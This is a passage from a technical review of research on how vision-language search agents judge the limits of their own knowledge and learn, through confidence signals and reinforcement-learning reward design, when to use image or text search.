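perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean it was less sure, so here the agent searches when the score is above the threshold.

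If "R. J. Mitchell" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 1 and 1, its perplexity is about 1.36. The first token has a probability of only 0.4 partly because the model could also have begun with "Reginald". This alternative wording raises the perplexity just as doubt about the answer would, although both versions name the same man. Measuring perplexity takes less computation than the agreement method because it needs one answer instead of eleven.

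The third and simplest signal is the model's own statement of whether it is certain. The developer can ask for this in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn. The statement is a yes or a no, so it needs no threshold.

### How well each signal works

Ding and colleagues tried the signals on three open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They used 1,600 questions from three datasets: Visual7W, which tests basic understanding of pictures, MMMU Pro, which has expert-level questions, and Dyn-VQA. Many Dyn-VQA questions have answers that change quickly or take several steps to find. The researchers counted how often the signal fitted the outcome, meaning that the model was confident and right or unsure and wrong. They call this alignment. Averaged over the three datasets, it came to:

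| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 54.9% | 75.9% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 66.7% | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 61.2% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 47.9% | 33.4% | 36.7% |

Agreement did best on two of the models but badly on Qwen2.5-VL, which tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Rewording the question between samples raised Qwen2.5-VL's alignment on Dyn-VQA from 54.5% to 80.3%, and comparing its answers with those of the other two models raised it to 82.1%. Neither change made much difference to the other models on that dataset, because their wrong answers already varied.

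When a model's stated confidence is wrong, it is usually too high, which is the more serious error for a search agent. On MMMU Pro, Qwen2.5-VL was certain and wrong on 37.6% of the questions, and unsure but right on only 13.3%. On Dyn-VQA, asking for confidence after the model answered instead of before raised the share of confident wrong answers from 13.5% to 67.1%. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence that it can answer the question.

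Having the model explain its answer before rating it worked better, and cut confident wrong answers on Dyn-VQA to 8.2%. Having it describe the picture first raised alignment from 49.1% to 71.8% on MMMU Pro, where pictures include sheet music and circuit diagrams, but lowered it slightly on Dyn-VQA.

High alignment is less impressive on a hard dataset, because a model can achieve it by rejecting all its answers. LLaVA-1.5 did this when the researchers told it that they didn't think its answer was right. Its alignment on Dyn-VQA was 90.0%, compared with 89.8% for agreement, and an agent that searched every time would have done as well. On Visual7W, agreement reached 70.8% and rejecting every answer reached 58.0%, so agreement was informative there.

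### What changes when the question has a picture

Each Dyn-VQA question comes in two forms, one with text only and one with an image. For example, the text form of one question asks how many humans have landed on Mars, and the image form shows Mars and asks how many have landed on "this planet". Ding and colleagues gave both forms to two multimodal models and asked them to state an answer and their confidence in it together.

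Both models were less accurate with the picture but had higher alignment. Adding the picture lowered DeepSeek-VL2's accuracy from 25.6% to 14.6% and raised its alignment from 55.9% to 65.3%. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their difficulty in combining pictures and text, and become suitably cautious.

Their figures support this only in part. When given the picture, DeepSeek-VL2 was right on 2–3% of the questions it was certain about and 18% of those it was unsure about, so its stated confidence was a misleading guide to when to search. It still scored well on alignment because it was unsure about most questions and got most of them wrong. When the question was in words, its confident answers were right more often than its unsure ones (30% against 22%). Qwen2.5-VL's confidence was useful with pictures, where 38% of its confident answers were right, compared with 13%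 of its unsure ones.

The researchers also printed the question at the bottom of the picture, as it might appear in a screenshot. This made both models more confident, and Qwen2.5-VL's confident wrong answers rose from 13.5% to 36.9%.

### Detecting the boundary by sampling in advance

Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of computation, and checking whether the answers agree cannot catch a mistake the model keeps repeating. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* by sampling beforehand, on questions with known answers. They had Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, an early open model, answer about 340,000 questions about pictures 30 times each. A text-only model then scored every answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct).

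For the ten answers in the Spitfire example, the average mark would be (6 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 3.4. If nine answers had named Camm and one Mitchell, the average would be 1.4, low enough to show that the most common answer was wrong despite an agreement of 0.9.

The researchers then trained a copy of the model to predict, from a new picture and question alone, whether it needed a search. The method therefore involves training, but the model learns from its own right and wrong answers and never practises searching. There are two variants:

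- The hard variant applies a threshold to the average marks before training, and the trained copy replies only "true" (search) or "false".
- The soft variant predicts a number from 1 to 5. It reverses the marks, so that 5 means a strong need to search, and 3.4 in the example becomes 2.6. The threshold comes in afterwards, so a developer can move it without retraining.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested both on a mixture of 600 questions, some of which needed outside knowledge and some of which did not. They measured quality in two ways, by a model's marks and by the share of matching tokens, both out of 100:

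| Method | Questions with a search | Model's marks | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 34.4 | 26.1 |
| Ask the model whether to search | 12.7% | 35.0 | 27.2 |
| Soft variant | 49.3% | 39.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard variant | 76.8% | 39.6 | 32.7 |
| Always search | 100% | 38.6 | 32.4 |

The soft variant cut searches by 50.7% and the hard variant by 23.2%. When a model graded the answers, both variants scored slightly better than searching every time, but the soft variant scored slightly worse on token matching. Including the time for the extra prediction, the soft variant cut the time spent before answering by 30.9% and the hard variant by 3.4%.

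Searching selectively can work better than always searching because search results sometimes make the model's answers worse. On NoCaps, where the model only has to caption pictures, always searching lowered the score from 50.1 to 30.4. The soft variant never searched on this dataset.

The saving also depends heavily on the mixture of test sets. Two of the six, NoCaps and Visual7W, hardly ever need a search. A crude rule that always searched on the other four and never on these two would search on two thirds of the questions. It would score 40.6 averaged over the full test sets, compared with 38.8 for the soft variant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recognising the kind of question, and less from knowing which facts the model has learned.

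The results were also weaker when Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with another model, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, because scores fell as the model searched less. Always searching scored 45.4 on the mixture. The soft variant searched on 54.8% of the questions and scored 42.5, and the hard variant searched on 25.0% and scored 39.4.

### Using one model's boundary for another

Sampling 30 answers to hundreds of thousands of questions is too expensive with a large commercial model. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore tried using the predictions for Qwen-VL-7B-Chat to decide when other models should search. GPT-4o scored 52.9 when it always searched, 53.0 with the soft variant and 54.1 with the hard one. Qwen-VL-Max, a larger Qwen model, rose from 49.3 to 51.1 with the soft variant and 50.6 with the hard one. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat lost nearly two points with the soft variant and almost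 nothing with the hard one.

The researchers attribute this to overlap in what models don't know, since no model has learned about events that happened after its training. However, they trained another version on people's judgements of whether a search would help, which contain no information about any model's knowledge. With this version, GPT-4o scored 55.3 while searching on only 38.3% of the questions, better than with either boundary taken from Qwen. A boundary taken from one model seems to help another mostly by identifying which questions call for a search. A small model's boundary would be a poor guide to obscure facts that only the larger model has learned.

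### Training a model to say it does not know

Another approach is to change the model so that it answers "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge, and to search whenever it gives that answer. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, made this change to LLaVA-1.5 but did not add a search tool. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of InfoSeek questions with clear pictures, and counted a fact as known if at least 70% of the answers were correct. The Spitfire example, with 60% correct, would count as unknown.

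The Visual-Idk ("I don't know") training set contains 20,000 of these questions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. When the model knows the fact, the correct answer is preferred over "I don't know", and when it doesn't, "I don't know" is preferred over the model's most confident wrong answer.

The main measure is the truthful rate, which adds the share of questions answered correctly to the share of unknown questions that the model declined. Song and colleagues tested the model on 3,000 further questions, 40% of them unknown. They told it to admit when it didn't know, and showed it one example of an answer and one of a refusal. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

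| Training | Correct | Unknown and declined | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| Imitating the preferred replies | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected replies (CPO) | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) gave the best overall result. It doubled the model's refusals of unknown questions but lowered its correct answers by 2.7 points. Simple imitation made the model refuse far more often, including on questions it could have answered, and lowered its correct answers by 17.9 points. Even after CPO, the model refused only about 61% of the unknown questions.

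Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what happens after the model refuses. A model without tools leaves the user without an answer, whereas a search agent can look it up, so most of the lost answers would become needless searches. The truthful rate gives equal weight to both kinds of success, but a developer with cheap searches might prefer the model trained by imitation.

Song and colleagues argue that the trained model recognises its limits and has not just memorised a refusal. As evidence, they measured the perplexity of "I don't know" before and after training with ORPO, a related method. It fell from 2.22 to 1.89 on unknown questions and from 2.42 to 2.14 on known ones. The lower perplexity means that training made the refusal likelier on both kinds of question, and it widened the gap between them only a little.

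### When the picture is weak or missing

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found models much less likely to admit ignorance. They asked seven open models, none specially trained to decline questions, whether a named object was in a picture, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. They then damaged or removed the picture.

With no picture, six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. Accuracy without a picture was 50–57% in the ordinary yes/no version of this test, so the models were mostly guessing. They also rarely chose "unknown" when a black mask covered three quarters of the picture, but a definite answer was often reasonable in that case because their accuracy in the yes/no version was still 76–81%.

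Under heavy visual noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78%, while the other models did so at most 16% of the time. Those two were also the least accurate under such noise in the yes/no version, at 60% and 54%, so choosing "unknown" often was justified. But neither ever chose it when the picture was missing.

The prompt may matter as much as the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown" in any of these conditions. But when Song and colleagues instructed the same model to admit ignorance, it declined about 84% of a set of questions about blurred and obscured photographs, before any training in refusal. All the questions in that set are unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A developer shouldn't rely on a model to report a missing or unreadable picture unprompted. Ordinary software can check for a missing file before the model answers.

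### How often frontier models guess

The models in these experiments are small, and several are old. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often the most capable models guess when they don't know the answer, which it calls the hallucination rate. Its test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions on a broad range of topics. It measures textual knowledge, so it doesn't show how often a model would guess at the name of a plane in a photograph.

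Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the two GPT-6.2 figures below, from November 2026. The others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October:

| Model | Company | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
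| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

More capable models aren't necessarily more cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon guesses more often than Argon, even though Carbon's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher.

The figure for Argon also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put its rate at 15% in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed test questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

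In the September results, Argon had a lower guessing rate than GPT-6 Astra but also answered fewer questions correctly, 50% compared with 63%. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Argon gave wrong answers to about 8% of all the questions and declined about 42%, while GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to about 19% and declined about 18%. Without a search tool, choosing GPT-6 Astra over Argon therefore means accepting more wrong answers in exchange for more correct ones.

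*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, suggests that models with less knowledge but low guessing rates may suit work with tools, because they can decline questions they cannot answer. If an agent searched whenever its model declined to answer, then at the latest guessing rates it would miss 4% of the necessary searches with Argon and 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These estimates hold only if the models behave the same way when a search tool is available, which the test doesn't measure.

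## Training a model to search only when needed

A developer can also skip the separate estimate and use reinforcement learning to train the model's search decisions with working search tools. If a correct answer receives a slightly smaller reward when the model has searched, the model should learn to search only when a search is likely to help.

MMSearch-R1 is the main example for questions about pictures. Wu and colleagues released it in June 2025 and published a revised paper at the ACL conference in July 2026. To build it, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 questions without first showing it examples of searching.

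### Eight attempts at each question

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in work on mathematical reasoning. One training step goes like this:

1. The software picks 512 training questions.
2. The model attempts each question eight times with randomness on, so the attempts differ. In one it may answer "R. J. Mitchell" at once, and in another it may search with the picture first.
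3. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, r.
4. The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question and works out its advantage:

   advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

5. It then adjusts the model so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

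Comparing attempts within a group accounts for the difficulty of the question. A right answer counts for more when most of the other attempts failed. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO avoids that extra computation by using the group's average instead.

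The record of an attempt contains the model's own words and the text that the search tools returned. Wu and colleagues leave the returned text out of the update, so the model still reads it but isn't trained to write like the web pages it found. They also keep the model from changing too fast by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing a word's probability and by penalising drift from the original model.

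They tested the model from step 50, when training had converged. By then it had made about 205,000 attempts and gone through the training set about five times. Training took roughly 230 hours of computing on H100 chips.

### What earns a reward

The reward for one attempt is

reward = (1 − α) × accuracy × search penalty + α × format

Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the model follows the layout rules, such as writing its reasoning before each action, and 0 otherwise. The weight α is 0.1. The search penalty is a multiplier equal to 1 if the model answered without searching and a smaller number, m, if it searched at all.

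The paper's values for the penalty factor m are easy to misread. The 2025 version gives 0.1, which would mean a right answer keeps only a tenth of its accuracy score after a search. The main text of the 2026 version gives 0.9, but its appendix still gives 0.1. The two figures agree if 0.1 is the fraction of the score removed and 0.9 is the fraction kept.

The choice changes what the model learns. Suppose that three of its eight attempts at the Spitfire question are right without a search, three are right after a search, and two are wrong, all in the correct format:

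| Attempts | Reward if m = 0.9 | Advantage | Reward if m = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without a search (3) | 1.00 | +0.70 | 1.00 | +1.29 |
| Right after a search (3) | 0.91 | +0.45 | 0.19 | −0.68 |
| Wrong (2) | 0.10 | −1.72 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

With a multiplier of 0.9, training encourages right answers both with and without a search, but slightly more without one. With a multiplier of 0.1, it discourages right answers found by searching almost as strongly as wrong answers.

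The evidence favours a multiplier of 0.9. Wu and colleagues tested values from 0.9 down to 0.6 and kept 0.9 for their other experiments. They also found that removing the penalty raised the reward only slightly, whereas removing a multiplier of 0.1 would have raised it a lot. About two thirds of the training questions need a search, so a model that answered every question correctly and searched only when needed would average a reward of 0.94 with a multiplier of 0.9, but only 0.45 with 0.1.

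The 2026 version also swaps α and 1 − α in the formula, which would give format 90% of the weight. This looks like a mistake, because the same paper recommends giving format minimal weight. When the researchers increased that weight, the model searched more and became less accurate.

### When a search pays

The formula implies a break-even rule. Let p be the chance that the model is right without searching and s the chance that it is right if it searches, and assume that the format is correct either way. The expected reward is 0.9 × p + 0.1 without a search and 0.9 × m × s + 0.1 with one. Searching therefore pays when

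m × s > p

In the second row below, the chances are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracies over five test sets, without search and with a fixed pipeline. The other rows are invented:

| Chance without search (p) | Chance with search (s) | Better choice if m = 0.9 | Better choice if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | Search (54% > 5%) | Search (6% > 5%) |
| 21.9% | 51.6% | Search (46.4% > 21.9%) | Answer (5.2% < 21.9%) |
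| 60% | 95% | Search (85.5% > 60%) | Answer (9.5% < 60%) |
| 90% | 95% | Answer (85.5% < 90%) | Answer (9.5% < 90%) |

With a multiplier of 0.1, a model that is right 60% of the time should guess even when a search would almost always give it the answer. With a multiplier of 0.9, it should skip the search only when searching would improve its accuracy very little.

The reward also penalizes the two possible mistakes very unequally. If the model searches when it already had the right answer, its reward falls by 0.09. If it skips a search that would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, its reward falls by 0.81, nine times as much. A model that is unsure of its own knowledge should therefore search, and this reward should produce some needless searches.

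The penalty is the same for one search as for two, so once the model has searched with the picture, adding a text search doesn't increase the penalty, even if the picture search has already answered the question. The reward also gives no credit for answering "I don't know", so a guess always scores at least as well.

### Choosing the training questions

The mixture of training questions matters too, because a model that practises only on questions it can't answer has no reason to learn restraint. Wu and colleagues began with 13,200 questions from three sources:

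- 5,400 ask about a pictured thing, from common ones such as a car to rare ones such as an astrolabe. The team searched the web for a picture and page about each, and GPT-4o wrote the question.
- 7,000 come from InfoSeek and mostly test facts about the thing in the picture.
- 800 come from people who chose a picture and wrote their own question.

To find out which of these needed a search, they trained a first version of the agent on the whole collection and had it attempt each question eight times. They sorted the questions by what happened:

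| Result of the eight attempts | Label |
|---|---|
| At least one right answer without any search | Search-free |
| Right only when it used image search | Needs image search |
| Right only when it used text search | Needs text search |
| Right only when it used both | Needs both |
| All eight wrong | Discarded |

The final set has about 3,400 questions that need some kind of search and 1,600 that need none.

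One lucky guess is enough for a question to count as search-free. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer on each try and makes eight tries without searching, it will be right at least once 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). With a 25% chance per try, this rises to 90%. Many search-free questions may therefore be ones the model usually gets wrong.

The opposite error is also possible, because the agent was free to search in every attempt. If it always searched on a question, its attempts don't show whether it could have answered without searching. This could be common, because the agent that assigned the labels had been trained on an unbalanced collection, and agents trained that way end up searching almost every time.

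These errors do less harm than they might, because the labels only determine which questions go into the training set and don't affect the reward. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question labeled "search-free" unaided and a 60% chance with a search, it still gets a higher reward on average by searching.

### How well it works

The table compares MMSearch-R1 with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three set-ups. "Prompted" means the untrained model had the same tools and instructions as MMSearch-R1 and decided for itself when to search. The search ratio is the share of the two allowed searches that the model used.

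| Test set | Untrained, no search | Untrained, prompted | Untrained, fixed pipeline | MMSearch-R1 | MMSearch-R1's search ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 20.3% | 46.4% | 52.9% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| InfoSeek | 20.1% | 43.8% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.6% |
| MMSearch | 12.8% | 40.4% | 52.2% | 53.8% | 88.5% |
| SimpleVQA | 38.4% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| LiveVQA | 17.8% | 34.2% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 76.2% |
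| Average | 21.9% | 43.1% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 67.1% |

MMSearch-R1 beat the fixed pipeline by 3 points on average with about a third fewer searches. It scored nearly as high as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model more than four times its size, which reached 55.1% using the fixed pipeline. But the gain on LiveVQA was only 0.4 points, and the 1.6-point gain on MMSearch, which has 171 questions with pictures, is within the normal variation between test runs. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests five times, but the spread they reported covers only randomness in testing, so results from a second training run might differ by more.

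Training increased the share of allowed searches the model used from 51.9% in the untrained, prompted version to 67.1% in MMSearch-R1. The untrained version's main fault was therefore skipping searches it needed.

Most of the improvement over the pipeline seems to come from better use of search. When Wu and colleagues ran MMSearch-R1 in the fixed pipeline, which performs both searches on every question, it scored more than 6 points higher than the untrained model. Its score there was roughly 58%, about 3 points higher than when it chose whether to search. Training improved its queries and its reading of the results, while letting it skip searches reduced both its accuracy and the number of search calls.

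On FVQA-test, MMSearch-R1 made about a third fewer searches than the pipeline (1.33 per question instead of 2), but took only 18% less time (16.2 seconds instead of 19.8). It spent 12.2 seconds waiting for searches, compared with 18.9 for the pipeline, but it also wrote out its reasoning, which took 4.0 seconds, compared with 0.9 for the pipeline's short answers. The amount of text processed was nearly the same for both.

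In a separate experiment, replacing the exact-match test in the reward with GPT-4o's judgement also raised accuracy, from 55.7% to 59.5%. Exact matching sometimes penalizes a good run because it rejects other forms of the correct name.

### Compared with imitation

A simpler way to teach a model when and how to search is to train it to copy a stronger model. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 13,200 questions and the same instructions, kept the 8,000 runs that ended in a correct answer, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce them. The model trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate on all five test sets, although it was trained on only 5,000 questions.

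The imitator also searched far less, using 37.7% of its allowed searches on average. One likely reason is that GPT-4o knows more than the small model. When GPT-4o names the designer of an obscure plane from memory, the imitator learns to answer such questions from memory without acquiring everything GPT-4o knows. Keeping only GPT-4o's right answers for training could make this worse by favouring questions that are easy for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the reward depends on the model's own successes and failures.

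The two models were trained on different questions, and the model trained by imitation made only one pass through its data, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation is a poor method in general.

### Without the penalty or the balanced questions

Wu and colleagues trained two more versions, one without the search penalty and one without the balanced questions. Both soon used nearly 100% of their allowed searches and earned slightly higher rewards than MMSearch-R1.

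The break-even rule explains the first result. Without a penalty, m is 1, so searching raises the expected reward whenever it improves the chance of a right answer at all. The second result occurs because the model gains only 0.09 in reward by skipping an unnecessary search but can lose 0.81 by skipping a necessary one. If nearly every training question needs a search, the model therefore gains little by learning to spot the exceptions, and searching every time is close to the best policy.

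### Self-knowledge or a sense of the question?

Wu and colleagues conclude that training helps the model recognise the limits of its knowledge. As evidence, they cite its search ratio, which was 42.5% on SimpleVQA and 88.5% on MMSearch, a benchmark of recent news and rare facts. They also find that the model answered more questions correctly without searching after training.

The variation between test sets is weak evidence, because the same pattern appears in models that never had this training:

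| Model | Search ratio on SimpleVQA | Search ratio on MMSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 38.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 42.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained by imitation | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| MMSearch-R1 | 42.5% | 88.5% |

Reinforcement learning widened the difference but didn't create it. A model could produce this pattern just by detecting that a picture looks like a news photograph, without estimating which particular facts it has learned. In the experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, a rule based only on the kind of question did about as well as a detailed estimate of the model's knowledge.

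The training mixture also affects how often the model searches. When Wu and colleagues trained with the same exact-match reward on a set with fewer search-free questions, the search ratio on SimpleVQA rose from 42.5% to 56.8%. The model presumably knew much the same facts in both cases, so it partly learned how often searching tends to be worthwhile.

MMSearch-R1's choices about when to search are still much better than chance. If it had used both searches on a random 67% of the questions and answered the rest as well as the untrained model does without search, it would have scored about 46%, but it actually scored 54.6%. The comparison is rough because training may have improved its unaided answers and it sometimes used only one search, but a gap of more than 8 points is hard to explain without some ability to pick the questions where search helps.

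A better test would use only one kind of question. Researchers could show the model a few hundred photographs of warplanes, ask who designed each one without letting it search, and then allow searching and see whether it searches less often for the planes it got right. If it searched just as often for those as for the others, it would have learned only that questions about warplanes usually need a search.

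### How often it searches for nothing

*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan et al., 2026) examined MMSearch-R1's runs on 2,000 questions from MMSearch-R1's own dataset. The model searched unnecessarily in over 30% of cases and failed to search when it needed to in over 10%. The dataset's test portion has only 1,800 questions, so at least some of the 2,000 came from the portion the model had trained on, and it might do worse on unfamiliar questions. The break-even rule predicts this imbalance between the two errors.

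A needless search can also make the answer worse. In *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of MMSearch-R1 with rebuilt search tools. On SimpleVQA, their copy searched on 45.8% of the questions and got 24.6% right, while the untrained model got 26.8% right without searching. The untrained model in a fixed pipeline got 19.2%.

Wu and colleagues found the reverse on the same test set, where searching raised accuracy by at least 13 points. The two teams used different tools. Wang and colleagues also counted only exact matches as correct, which lowers every score and may penalise some set-ups more than others. On the other four test sets, Wang and colleagues' copy beat both the fixed pipeline and direct answers, but it again scored far below the original.

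*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search generally makes text models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining those that have none. The effect is stronger in models that reason at length and when the search results are poor, and it grows over a conversation. MMSearch-R1's reward does nothing to prevent this, since an invented answer gets the same reward as a refusal.

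### Penalising only needless searches

A flat penalty lowers the model's score for every search, whether or not the search was needed. Sathish and colleagues penalize only unneeded searches. Before training, they have the model answer each question once without tools. If the answer is right, they mark the question as search-free. During training, if the model searches on a search-free question and answers correctly, it keeps only a tenth of its accuracy score. Searches on all other questions carry no penalty.

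The method applies a multiplier of 0.1 where it makes some sense, but a single attempt is an unreliable test of whether the model needs to search. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of naming the Spitfire's designer unaided and a 90% chance with a search. One time in four, the first attempt will succeed and the question will count as search-free. Searching will then earn an average of only 9% of the full reward, compared with 25% for guessing, so the model is rewarded more for guessing. Requiring, say, six right answers in eight attempts would avoid most such cases but would take more computing.

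Sathish and colleagues report that their model is more accurate and searches more efficiently than one trained with the flat penalty. Their full method also rewards varied queries and careful checking of results, so the new penalty accounts for only part of the gain.

### A penalty that follows the model

The questions a model can answer without searching also change as it trains. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions an agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between training steps 100 and 300, though this agent searched only with text. Labels made before training to mark which questions need a search would have been wrong for many questions by the end.

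They also tried rewarding only right answers. By step 50, the agent was searching on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for searching, accuracy fell below that of the version without one, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed. Wu and colleagues saw no such collapse with their mild penalty, but their training curves end at about step 100, too early to show that a flat penalty is safe in longer training.

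SAAS repeatedly checks what the current model can do. For each question, the model makes one group of attempts with search switched off and another with it switched on. The penalty depends on the outcome:

- If enough attempts succeed without search, every search costs a fixed amount.
- If none succeeds without search but some succeed with it, only the extra searches cost anything. An attempt with four searches pays for two if another attempt found the right answer with two.
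- If the results are unclear, searching is free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and Tang and colleagues switch it on only after accuracy has stopped improving, so that the model learns how to search before it learns when to stop. These are the averages over seven sets of text questions, for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
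| No search | 29.1% | 0 |
| Search-R1, an earlier search agent | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS was about 1 point less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was more accurate (45.8% against 43.6%) and also made fewer searches (1.13 against 1.89). The method needs extra attempts during training, and nobody has shown that it works equally well when the model must also decide whether to search with an image.

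### Scoring accuracy and economy separately

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that the trouble lies in combining accuracy and economy into one reward. A large penalty stops the model from using tools it needs. A small one gets lost when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the difference between right and wrong answers dominates. If w is the weight on economy, the advantage is approximately

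advantage ≈ (accuracy reward − its mean) / its standard deviation + a term proportional to w

so the second term disappears as w shrinks.

This is only partly true of MMSearch-R1. In the Spitfire example above, the penalty is weak: the rewards for right answers with and without a search differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while those for right answers after a search and wrong ones differ by more than two. But if all eight attempts are right and half of them searched, the rewards are 1.00 without a search and 0.91 with one, and the advantages become +1 and −1. The penalty then has its full effect, and these are the questions where the model should stop searching.

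Yan and colleagues calculate two advantages for their agent, Metis, which can search with text or images and run code. The first compares all attempts on accuracy. The second compares only the correct ones, scoring each 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of tool calls. A correct answer scores 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one and 0.33 with two. Wrong answers get no credit for using fewer tools. Early in training, few questions have two or more correct answers to compare, so training focuses on accuracy first.

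In the most striking comparison, Metis used tools 2% of the time and was more accurate than a model with ordinary GRPO training, which used them 98% of the time. These rates include running code as well as searching, and a model could often answer the questions from the picture alone. On a test like MMSearch, where the untrained Qwen model got only 12.8% right without search, a model that used tools 2% of the time would get most questions wrong.

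None of these three penalties distinguishes a needless image search from a needless text search, but *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards image search when the model is unsure what the picture shows and text search when it is unsure of the facts.

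## Choosing between image search and text search

An agent that has decided to search must also choose between image search and text search. The choice depends on whether the model can name the thing in the picture and whether it knows the fact needed to answer the question. Wu and colleagues put this rule into MMSearch-R1's instructions. *ProMSA* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule for its agent, which searches a collection of Wikipedia pages.

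Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *M3Searcher*, give the example of a photograph of a theatre with the question "Where did the architect of this theatre die?" The building is the National Theatre in Oslo, and its architect was Henrik Bull. The rule gives four cases:

| Can the model name the theatre? | Does it know where the architect died? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer without searching |
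| Yes | No | Text search |
| No | Yes, once it has the name | Image search, then answer |
| No | No | Image search, then text search |

The agent may have to check what it knows more than once. In the example, it finds the theatre's name with an image search, the architect's name with a text search and the place of death with another text search.

The rule doesn't cover questions whose missing evidence is a picture, which may need text-to-image search. When Yin and colleagues removed text-to-image search from ModalSearcher, its accuracy fell by 9.2 points on VisBrowse-Bench, where agents have to find new pictures, but by only 1.6 points on MMSearch and 1.0 on BrowseComp-VL.

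An image search can also fail to find a correct page. ProMSA's agent can then repeat the search, excluding pages it has already seen, or switch to text search. Among the questions on which the agent searched, it had found a correct page for 39.1% after one round and 52.7% after three.

### When writing in the picture gives the name

MMSearch-R1's instructions list logos and text among the things that can identify a picture. If a theatre's name is legible above the door, the agent can copy it into a text query and skip the image search. The agent in *MTA-Agent* has one tool for extracting all visible text from a picture and another for reverse image search. Text in a picture can also be more exact than a visual match. A serial number identifies one particular Spitfire, while an image search may return Spitfires in general.

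An agent can rely on writing in an image for its text search only if the writing names the right thing. Yan and colleagues, who built ProMMSearchAgent, show a run in which the agent had to find where an event took place from a group photograph on an orange carpet. The agent could read the Adobe and Warner Bros. Discovery logos, but these didn't name the event. It ran an image search, found a page title mentioning the Easterseals Disability Film Challenge, and then used text search to find the location, Sony Pictures Studios in Culver City.

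### Untrained models favour text search

Models that can search with both images and text often underuse image search. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with CogPlanner, a set of hand-written prompts for planning searches. The model used only text search on 99.0% of the questions in their own test set, MMSearchVQA. M3Searcher, which they trained from the same model, used both kinds of search on 72.9% of the questions. The two systems also had different prompts, so training may not explain the whole difference.

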